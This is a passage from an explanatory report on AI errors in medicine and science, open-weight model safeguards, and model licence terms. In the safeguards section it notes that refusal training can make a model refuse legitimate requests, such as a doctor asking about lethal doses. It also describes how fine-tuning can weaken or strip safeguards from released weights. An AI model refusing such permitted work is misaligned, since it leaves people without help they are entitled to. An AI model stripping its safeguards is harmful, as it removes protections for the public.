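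When given the full description directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group. Many had left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete.

People also struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they had filtered out very few of the errors. In one extreme case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, the other received advice to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer.

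These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but that would not make lay people better at recognising the remaining errors.

### Authors, reviewers and invented references

An invented reference should be one of the easiest errors to catch, since anyone can search for the title. Topaz and colleagues estimated that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contains an invented reference. *The Lancet* published their audit as a research letter on 7 May 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as invented. The share of affected papers had already risen from one in 2,828 in 2023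 to one in 458 in 2025. Topaz told 林 that in the worst case, a cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were invented.

The true number is probably higher. The audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers*), and a work that doesn't exist is less likely to have one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead counted references that matched no known work, subtracted the rate of such failures before ChatGPT, and treated the excess as invented. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz also used, the excess reached 27 per 10,000 references in August 2025, while Topaz's count works out at roughly 1.5 per 10,000 even in early 2026.

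Zhao and colleagues also come closest to measuring how often anyone catches these errors. They followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to the published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained, so authors, reviewers and editors had together removed about one in seven.

Researchers in artificial intelligence are no better at catching errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan by the company GPTZero of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers, though three to five reviewers had read each one. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report a higher rate, with at least two likely invented references in about one NeurIPS paper in 20. GPTZero had people confirm every case, which may explain part of the difference.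 At ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, reviewers caught many invented references, but at the final check the chairs still found non-existent sources in more than 100 accepted papers, which they then rejected.

Audits make mistakes too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) withdrew an earlier estimate of 17% because the software had misread references in PDF files. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented. The two large audits also end in February 2026 or earlier, too soon to show whether harsher penalties have since reduced the number of invented references.

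### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a matter of attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). People have limited attention, and after a tool has been right 50 times in a row, they have little reason to focus on its next answer. Trusting the tool in this way is often sensible, which makes the habit hard to train away.

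Fluent writing may make errors harder to catch. A junior doctor who is unsure of a dose may hesitate or add a question mark, but a model's text can be just as fluent when the dose is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Users cannot detect some errors without the original source. The summary in the dosing case gave 75 milligrams, which is an ordinary dose of docetaxel, and nothing else on the page contradicted it, so even a very attentive reader would have had to open the record to catch the error. Nabla's customers could not check the original recordings once the company had erased them. Zhao and colleagues think that, in research papers, real references that don't support the claim are more common than invented ones and harder to detect. People defer more to outputs that are harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive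 reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

### Bias that no single answer reveals

Suppose a tool recommends a scan for 30% of rich patients and 20% of poor patients with the same symptoms. Each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a doctor would need to compare about 290 patients from each group. A test that varies only the patient's wealth in otherwise identical cases, like the one by Omar and colleagues, can find the difference much faster.

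Seeing many patients may not be enough either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

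At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct answer was 50 for both. They had given the drug to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second. At those rates, about 19 of 30 patients in the first group would recover and 14 of 30 in the second, so the physicians' decisions made the false labels look true. A medical model that recommends less treatment for one group of patients could mislead its users in the same way.

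### What checking costs

In the invented hospital example from earlier, reading a record takes 20 minutes, reading its summary takes 2, and checking only doses and allergies takes 3. Suppose 2% of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, half of these errors concern doses or allergies, and readers notice none of the 20 from the summary alone. A reader who compares every summary with the record and catches 80% of the errors misses 4.

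| Way of working | Staff time | Summary errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records without the tool | 333 hours | None |
| Read only the summaries | 33 hours | 20 |
| Read the summaries and check doses and allergies | 83 hours | 12 |
| Compare every summary with the whole record | 367 hours | 4 |

As before, the full check takes longer than working without the tool, here by 33 hours. The short check keeps most of the time saved but misses more than half of the errors. The assumption that readers catch 80% of errors in the full check may be optimistic. If they caught only 65%, the rate at which physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice, 7 errors would remain after the full check.

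Checking catches fewer errors per hour when the model is more accurate. At an error rate of 2%, the short check takes 50 hours and catches 8 errors, or about 6 hours per error. At 0.2%, it takes about 60 hours per error. Patients are safer overall, but the hospital will find the check harder to justify and doctors will be more tempted to skip it.

Real trials also suggest that using a model carefully takes time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to complete them.

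### What improves detection

Linked sources give users only limited help in deciding which answers to trust. In the dermatology study, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians rating it judged that at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if the model's answer seemed to have support, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the support themselves, the study can't prove that the citations caused them to abandon their correct answers.

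In the dosing case, a link from the summary to the first prescription might have made things worse. The doctor would have clicked on it, found 75 milligrams in the record and felt reassured. A list of every docetaxel dose in the record, with dates, would have shown the reduction to 60.

Warnings about particular answers can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's general test accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models detecting the error, so if all three also tended to keep the old dose, the light would be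 green despite the mistake.

Software can do most of the searching for invented references. Russinovich and colleagues built a checker that costs about 4 cents per paper, or roughly $210 for all 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. It can establish that a cited work exists, but someone still has to read the work to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Which errors to leave to the user

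It is fair to hold authors responsible for invented references, because they can see exactly what to look up and the search is quick. A company whose tool writes references could run the same search before displaying them, so it has little excuse not to. Authors should also be responsible for misdescribing a real paper. Checking a description takes longer, but even before language models existed, scientists were supposed to read the works they cite.

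A doctor can fairly be held responsible for checking a dose if the hospital allows time for it and the relevant entries are easy to find in the tool. The doctor in the dosing case had access to the record and is therefore partly to blame. But the hospital and the company had good reason to expect a missed error, because trained physicians with more than 12 minutes per case often follow wrong advice.

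It would be unfair to expect patients using a chatbot at home to recognise bad medical advice. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such systems with real users before offering them to the public. Whoever deploys the systems is responsible for that testing.

An individual user also can't be responsible for finding a bias, or a general tendency to keep old doses, that appears only across many outputs. The releaser and the company can test for both with altered patient records, and the hospital can compare summaries across its wards. Users can report odd-looking answers, but somebody has to collect the reports before anyone can see a pattern.

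## Safeguards before and after the weights are released

Users cannot catch every error, so other people have to prevent some of them. They can choose the training data, train the model to behave in certain ways, build checks around it or control who gets it. The choice matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because whoever downloads the weights gets everything that training put into them but none of the filters or monitoring on the releaser's servers.

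### Leaving data out

A model has trouble producing what it never learned, so a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Arc Institute did this with Evo 2, which it trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because they did not want an openly shared model to help anyone design a virus that infects people.

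They then checked whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2's ratings of mutated proteins from human viruses were unrelated to how well those proteins worked in experiments. When testers tried to make the model produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The exclusion also means that Evo 2 is little help to a laboratory studying how flu viruses mutate.

The company EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with the open version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

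O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long such gaps last in a language model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of documents and others on a filtered set. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of terms typical of research that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the main training set, the team deleted every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. For the final phase of training, they also tried having a small language model read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

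O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test. They dropped many of its questions because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. On the remaining questions, the filtered models scored much lower on the excluded topics than the unfiltered one, and they did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

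The filtered models could still answer questions about the excluded topics if the prompt contained a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about those topics, hoping this would make the models even harder to retrain. This did no better than filtering alone, and it would suit a scientific model poorly because honest users would also receive the false statements.

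Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that excluding training data works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. One group found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Inventing references is also a general tendency, and no particular set of papers causes it, so developers have nothing specific to exclude.

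Developers can also leave out data that is merely bad. A medical group can drop retracted papers and withdrawn guidelines, for example, which takes little effort and removes one source of wrong advice. Where the problem is bias in what scientists have studied, developers can rebalance the data instead. *ESMC 6B hf*, the model card for a 2026 protein model from the research organisation Biohub, describes grouping sequences that are at least 70% identical, so that a bacterium sequenced thousands of times doesn't dominate the training. Biohub says that this only partly corrects the bias towards well-studied species. Careful selection has limits too. Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers, but the model still repeated common falsehoods.

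Most makers of scientific models can't make full use of exclusion because they start from a base model already trained on much of the internet. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The university in the dosing case could choose which cancer papers to add, but the base-model developer chose the rest of the training data.

### How many biology models have a safeguard

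Evo 2 and ESM3 are unusual in having safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds documented safeguards in only 3.2% of them, or about 38. More than half of these are general models from leading AI companies, and nearly all such models have safeguards. Only 1.4% of the biology-specific models do. Across all the models, only 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before release.

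These numbers make the situation look worse than it is. Nearly half of the models design proteins or small molecules, and many would be of little use to someone planning harm. Only about 23% have open weights, and developers may have taken precautions without reporting them. But Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards it counted work. It was also looking for measures against biological misuse, so a model it counted as safeguarded could still have had no test for bias or wrong answers.

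### Training a model to refuse, admit doubt and treat groups alike

Developers add refusal training after a model has learned its subject. They train it on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines similar requests. This addresses deliberate misuse and costs far less than training a new model, but the model can also refuse honest users whose questions resemble dangerous ones. For example, a doctor has good reason to ask what dose of a drug would kill a patient, and a model that refuses to answer is useless in an emergency.

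Developers can limit how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a test of whether models refuse high-risk biology questions while still answering ordinary ones. SecureBio found very large differences between models, and also found that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless requests. Developers who release a model therefore can't excuse weak safeguards by arguing that stronger ones would have made it useless to scientists.

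Refusing does nothing about honest mistakes, for which a developer can train the model to admit doubt. Suppose a right answer earns one point in training, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. The model then does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer costs k points instead, and p is the chance of being right, answering pays only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k/(1 + k)

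With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A medical releaser might want a high k and accept that the model will often decline to answer. The model also has to estimate p well, which it can learn in a narrow field, as Ibis0 did with biological hypotheses. This might not have helped in the dosing case, because the model copied a figure that was in the record and so could have been confident but wrong.

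To make a model treat groups alike, a developer can train it on pairs of cases that differ only in a detail such as the patient's income, with the same correct advice for both. Somebody with medical knowledge has to choose the pairs, because some differences should change the advice. A model trained to ignore sex would recommend drugs without checking whether the patient is pregnant. The developer then has to test the model on cases left out of training. Brixi and colleagues ran this kind of test on Evo 2, which people may use to judge whether a genetic variant causes disease, and found that it worked comparably well for people of different ancestries.

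All of these habits are stored in the weights, so they reach everyone who downloads the model. Later training can weaken them.

### Filters, retrieval and source checks

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Companies that host their models rely heavily on filters. According to Epoch AI, 95% of the leading general models with safeguards use filters, compared with 6% (about one model) of the biology-specific models with safeguards. Filters are cheap to run and easy to update, but crude ones block legitimate research. Galactica's, for example, blocked queries about AIDS.

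Filters also don't come with the weights. Biohub lets anyone use its protein model for free on its website, where it restricts keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins. Anyone who downloads the model runs it without those restrictions. Before publishing the weights, Biohub tested how much the model would help with tasks relevant to misuse, and concluded from its risk assessments that release was acceptable. It was right to test first, because a releaser has to judge an open model by what it can do without the filters.

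Retrieval is the main safeguard against unfaithful output. Instead of answering from memory, the tool works in four steps:

1. It splits a collection of documents, such as guidelines or a patient's record, into short passages.
2. It searches them for the passages closest to the question.
3. It puts those passages into the prompt and tells the model to answer from them.
4. It shows the answer with links to the passages.

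O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models that a model can use supplied text well even if it knows little about the subject. They regarded this as a weakness because a malicious user could supply the missing knowledge. It is an advantage for an honest user, since a small model given good sources can answer questions it could not answer from memory.

In the dosing case, though, the search might have found the first docetaxel prescription and missed the note that reduced the dose. The dated list of doses suggested earlier avoids this problem, and a plain search for the drug's name can produce that list without a language model.

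A tool can also check the summary after the model has written it. It splits the summary into single statements, finds the relevant passage in the record for each, and uses a second model to check whether the passage supports the statement. This would catch a mention of a drug that the patient never took. It would probably have missed the wrong dose of 75 milligrams, because the record does contain a prescription for that amount. To catch that error, the tool must also look for later entries that contradict the statement, and the company would have thought to include this only if it had already considered changed doses.

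False alarms are the main drawback of running an automatic check. In the previous section's example, 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. A check that catches 80% of these errors but also flags 5% of the good summaries would flag 16 bad summaries and 49 good ones. Doctors would need a little over three hours to review the 65 flags at three minutes each. Checking doses and allergies in every summary took 50 hours and caught only 8 errors. But three out of four flags would be false, and doctors who notice this may start to dismiss flags without checking them.

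Retrieval and source checks depend on the documents and the task, so the integrator usually has to build them. The releaser can make this easier by publishing working code for both with the weights.

### Staged release and access requests

A releaser can also limit who gets the model at first. Tse and colleagues point out that a company can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. Waiting keeps both options available and leaves time for a trial with a few partners, though it delays wider access and the releaser has to choose the partners.

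EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters and kept the largest version, with 98 billion, on its own servers. Biohub's *ESM3*, the announcement of the model, promised early access to the hosted version based on how much an applicant's project could advance science. The larger versions were better at difficult design tasks, so this approach restricted access to the most capable model while leaving outside researchers a smaller one to study.

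Access forms for open weights often check much less. Applicants for ESM3's small version tick boxes to accept the licence and promise non-commercial use. Google requires applicants for its earlier MedGemma to log in and accept its terms, then approves their requests immediately. Such a form records that somebody agreed to the conditions, which may matter in a legal dispute, but it doesn't show whether the applicant is a legitimate user, such as a hospital.

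In a real check, somebody reads the applicant's answers about who they are and what they want to do. Epoch AI does this for its database of biology models. It removed the information about safeguards from the published version, and researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for the full one. The same method would work for weights, but it takes staff time. If 3,000 people a year asked for the university's oncology model and each request took ten minutes, the university would need 500 hours. It could instead approve most people automatically and read only the requests from those who plan to use the model on patient records. Reading 60 such requests would take ten hours.

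In the dosing case, those ten hours might have been worthwhile. The company had no reason to conceal its plan to summarise hospital records and would have stated it. The university could have replied that it had never tested the model for this. It would also have had the company's address and could have written to the company when it posted the corrected model.

A developer can give people partial access by putting part of a model on the user's machine and keeping the rest on a server, so that nobody can run the model without the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues describe this as a possible stage before full release. But the two parts have to exchange data constantly, which slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden part. A hospital that wants to work without outside connections would also lose its main reason for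 choosing open weights.

### Which safeguards last, and for whom

People who have the weights can remove many safeguards, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make removing them laborious. How much this matters depends on who has the weights.

| Safeguard | Comes with the weights? | For an honest developer or user | Against a determined misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exclusion | Yes | Lasts through ordinary further training | Slows them down |
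| Refusal training | Yes | Can weaken by accident, so needs retesting | Weak |
| Training on doubt and equal treatment | Yes | Useful, but needs retesting after changes | Not meant for this |
| Filters | Only if the releaser supplies them | Work as long as they are switched on | Weak |
| Retrieval and source checks | No, the integrator builds them | Useful against unfaithful text | Not meant for this |
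| Vetted access | No | Tells the releaser about planned uses | Works until someone shares a copy |

Data exclusion is the most durable of these safeguards against a malicious user, but it is not permanent. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a specific task may circumvent Evo 2's exclusions. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood every attack they tried. A single leak can defeat vetting, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

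Hardware cost is a weak safeguard for scientific models because many of them are small. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that people can download and one that they can use. In early 2025, the graphics processors needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, which kept most individuals from running it themselves. A model with 8 billion parameters, the size of many specialist models, can run on a personal computer.

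A releaser also can't prevent much misuse alone if other models offer the same help. SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in a handful of closed models and warns that these guardrails provide little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models also exist. This partly excuses a releaser whose model adds nothing dangerous to what is already available, but not the first group to release a model with a dangerous ability.

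Honest users don't want to remove safeguards, but they may damage them by accident. An integrator that receives a filter with the weights will probably leave it on, and a hospital wants its source checks to work. But when O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on harmless encyclopedia-style text, a safeguard added after the original training quickly stopped working, although the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the excluded topics. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that standard tests often fail to reveal such damage. The releaser should therefore publish its safety tests so that integrators can repeat them after fine-tuning.

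The fact that anyone can remove a safeguard is therefore a poor reason for a releaser to leave it out. The argument has some force for safeguards concerning toxins, but very little for those concerning drug doses, because no hospital would have disabled a check that warned its doctors about an outdated dose.

### The dispute over tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Under their tiered approach, developers could release a model with little potential for harm straight to the public, but would keep a more dangerous one restricted until they had shown that it was safe. Özcan and colleagues object to treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about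 400 times as large as others.

They also argue that companies' voluntary policies are not enough, because one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they think waiting for it would be a mistake, because by then the weights would already be widely distributed.

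Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that restriction can make matters worse. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and the argument starts from countries that cannot train advanced models themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. For the rest, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to run AI on their own terms. If rich countries restrict the weights and offer nothing in return, Gomes expects three results:

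- People get models through informal channels that nobody supervises.
- Countries become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.
- Demand moves to suppliers outside Western regulation.

Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and the danger might be no smaller.

Gomes supports this with evidence from related restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people get around bans, but not that restricting weights leads to more harm. A ban that some people evade may still prevent a good deal of harm, so Gomes would need to compare the harm from evasion with the harm that the restriction prevented.

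Gomes argues more convincingly that closed models share part of the problem. Some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too. Gomes would therefore build controls into the chips that run AI and have an international body oversee them, somewhat like the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Such chips would have to replace or work alongside millions of existing ones, so the proposal can't help anyone who releases a model soon.

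The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Gomes accepts safety tests and staged release as a first filter, and mainly objects to restricting models without offering a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. Özcan and colleagues want openness where developers can manage the risk. They still disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. Tiered release requires a developer to show that a model is safe before publishing it, while researchers in poorer countries wait. Gomes's approach gives those researchers the model sooner, but the public bears the risk that the safeguards fail.

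There is a strong case for waiting to release a model that could help someone design a virus, because a mistake could kill many people and nobody could recall the weights. But few people could do much harm on purpose with the university's oncology model, and clinics that can't afford commercial tools might benefit from it. A form that asks applicants about their planned uses, approves nearly everyone and warns them about untested uses would keep the model available to those clinics. The company would also have received the warning before it sold the tool to the hospital.

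## Usage terms and whether they can be enforced

A form that warns applicants about untested uses can also require them to accept usage terms before they download the model. Releasers write these terms to forbid certain uses and to settle in advance who pays if something goes wrong. Both aims depend on whether anyone can enforce the terms once copies of the model have spread.

### Google's terms for MedGemma

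Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) covers MedGemma and Google's other open health models. Suppose the company in the dosing case had built its tool on MedGemma. Clause 3.3 makes the company and its customers "solely responsible for Outputs", so Google would treat the wrong dose as their responsibility even if Google's training caused the error. Under clause 4.3, Google supplies the model "as is", with no promise that it works, and leaves the company to decide whether it suits hospital records. Clause 4.4 bars the company from claiming damages from Google, as far as the law allows.

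Clause 4.5 is an indemnity, the kind of clause the AMA objects to. If the patient sued Google over the company's use of MedGemma, the company would have to pay Google's legal costs and any damages. This protects Google only as far as the company can pay. If the patient won $2 million from Google and the company had $300,000, Google would still lose $1.7 million. A large releaser that deals with small start-ups therefore has a financial reason to test its models, even if the start-ups have agreed to indemnify it.

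Clause 3.2 forbids any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. A manufacturer usually has to show that a device is safe and watch for problems after sale, and Google wants whoever builds the device to do that work. This is reasonable, since the builder chooses the device's purpose. But the regulator is not bound by the contract and can decide for itself who the manufacturer is. Clause 4.6 therefore lets Google end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, or if Google reasonably concludes that a regulator may treat it as the manufacturer because of what the user is doing. The user must then delete every copy of the model and everything made from it, so a hospital could lose a working tool even if it had done nothing wrong.

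Under clause 3.1 of MedGemma's terms, anyone who shares the model, or one adapted from it, must include Google's restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next recipient and give them a copy of the terms. Google also counts a model as adapted from MedGemma if someone trained it on MedGemma's output to make it perform similarly.

Most of the restrictions are in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, automated decisions in healthcare that affect people's rights or well-being, and attempts to get around safety filters. It also forbids generating content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people". Read literally, this covers unintentional harm. If MedGemma had learned to recommend fewer scans for poor patients, a hospital using it would break the policy, even though the bias came from Google's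 training. A court might read the ban more narrowly, because most of the items listed with it concern deliberate abuse such as harassment and incitement to violence.

None of these clauses binds the patient, who never agreed to them. Google and the company can agree on which of them pays, but they cannot waive the patient's claim, and European product law expressly bars makers from excluding their liability to injured people.

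### Four other kinds of licence

Other model licences set fewer conditions than Google's, or different ones. The table compares what four kinds of licence would have meant for the company in the dosing case.

| Licence | What it restricts | Could the company have sold its tool? | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | No uses, but anyone who passes the model on must keep the licence text and notices | Yes | Very common; Google chose Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 |
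| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Thirteen kinds of use, including discrimination and medical advice | Doubtful | Still in use, as are similar licences |
| EvolutionaryScale's Cambrian non-commercial licence | Commercial use | No | Still applies to the small open version of ESM3 |
| ImpACT, from the Allen Institute for AI | Harmful uses, and sharing, with tighter limits at higher risk grades | Depends on the grade | The institute has moved its Dolma dataset to another licence |

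OpenRAIL-M is a behavioural-use licence, meaning it permits reuse but forbids the uses it lists. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote it for AI models in general after designing a similar one for its own language model, BLOOM. Like Google, BigScience holds users accountable for the output, offers no warranty and requires anyone who shares the model to pass the restrictions on. Unlike Google, it does not make ordinary users cover the releaser's losses. The licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, which would have obliged the company to try to install the university's corrected model.

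OpenRAIL-M is a poor fit for a medical model because it forbids using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A university that released an oncology model under it would forbid the model's most obvious use. The university could point to the ban after an injury, but critics could fairly ask why it had trained the model on treatment guidelines. It is also unclear whether summarizing a hospital record counts as interpreting medical results.

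Developers have both added and dropped such restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image generator Stable Diffusion moved from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute stopped using the ImpACT licence for Dolma, a collection of training text, which allowed it to release the language models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0.

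### How common restrictions are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, covered 61.4% of the models. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues found behavioural-use licences on only 12.1% of models.

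Much of the difference comes from the samples. McDuff and colleagues studied 1.7 million models, including many that few people use. Only about 650,000 of them had a licence, and the 12.1% appears to be a share of those, which would be about 5% of all the models. Among the 425 licensed models in the later sample, 25% had an acceptable use policy. Popular models are therefore about twice as likely to carry restrictions, probably because large companies such as Meta and Google publish many of them.

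The result also depends on what counts as having a policy. Chae and colleagues did not count the policy for Alibaba's Qwen models because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting their policy would have raised the share with a policy to about 40%.

It is unclear whether restrictions are spreading. McDuff and colleagues describe growing adoption, but also cite their earlier finding that behavioural-use licences had passed 20% by around the end of 2023. The licences' share may have fallen since then even if their number has grown.

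Neither study counts scientific models separately. A group that adapts a base model often inherits its terms, so a model built on Llama comes with Meta's restrictions, while a group that starts from an Apache-licensed model can choose its own terms. McDuff and colleagues also run a free tool for writing licences, which people used to create 308 licences in 14 months. Users often chose clauses against deception. They least often chose clauses about activities that risk death or injury, which is the risk that matters most for a medical model.

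### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open-source licences work because copyright protects software. Copying a program without permission is unlawful, and the licence gives permission on certain conditions, which someone can lose by breaking them. If there is no copyright, the licence's conditions can't be enforced this way.

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US copyright probably does not protect model weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author with creative control over the work. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

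Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ from a compiled program, which copyright protects even though hardly anyone can read it, because the program is translated from code that a person wrote and weights have no such original. They also doubt that a developer can claim ownership of the weights through the training data, since most developers do not own the texts and select them largely by automatic means. A medical group that picked its papers by hand might have a better claim to the selection, but it would still have to show that the weights reproduce that selection.

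Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can usually run the same weights with other software. Google licenses its code for the health models under Apache 2.0, so its restrictions apply to the weights, where its copyright claim is weakest. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights.

### Whether the user agreed

A releaser without copyright can still rely on a contract. According to Henderson and Lemley, US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had to click to accept them, but not if the terms were just somewhere on the site. Google is therefore in a good position to enforce its terms for MedGemma, which people must accept before downloading the model. Newman and Sawicki (2026) point out in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that very few users read the terms of generative AI services, but clicking without reading usually doesn't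 prevent enforcement.

Google's terms are harder to enforce once someone shares a copy of a model. A contract binds only the people who made it, and Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Google tries to bind later users by applying its terms to the models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and by treating any use as acceptance, but a person who has never seen the terms has hardly agreed to them. Google could sue whoever breached the terms by sharing the copy, but that person might be a student who can't pay damages.

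Even terms that a user has accepted may be unenforceable in the United States. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including some contract claims, that in effect assert copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce. A ban on impersonating people has a better chance, because it protects privacy and doesn't just control copying. Whether non-commercial terms such as EvolutionaryScale's can be enforced may depend on which federal appeals court hears the case.

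Henderson and Lemley think that specific terms with little connection to copying are the most likely to be enforceable. Google's indemnity seems to be such a term, since it concerns only who pays for an injury. The clauses that protect Google financially may therefore be easier to enforce than some clauses meant to protect the public, at least against companies that clicked to accept the terms.

### A policy beside a permissive licence

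Some organisations release a model under Apache 2.0 and list forbidden uses separately, as Alibaba does with Qwen. Chae and colleagues argue that the list conflicts with the licence, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use the model and already contains all the conditions for redistributing it. The standard definition of open source also rules out licences that exclude particular fields of work.

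A small scientific group could easily mistake a note on a model card for a binding restriction. Suppose the university had labelled its oncology model Apache 2.0 and written "for research and teaching only" on the model card. The company could have sold its hospital tool without breaking the licence. The note would probably not have been a binding condition, but it would still have been a warning, and ignoring it could have been careless.

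The university could have avoided the conflict by putting the restriction in the licence itself. This would have been possible even with an Apache-licensed base model, because Apache 2.0 allows people who modify a work to add their own terms to their modifications. Chae and colleagues have drafted a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with an acceptable use policy attached.

### Restrictions that disappear as models are reused

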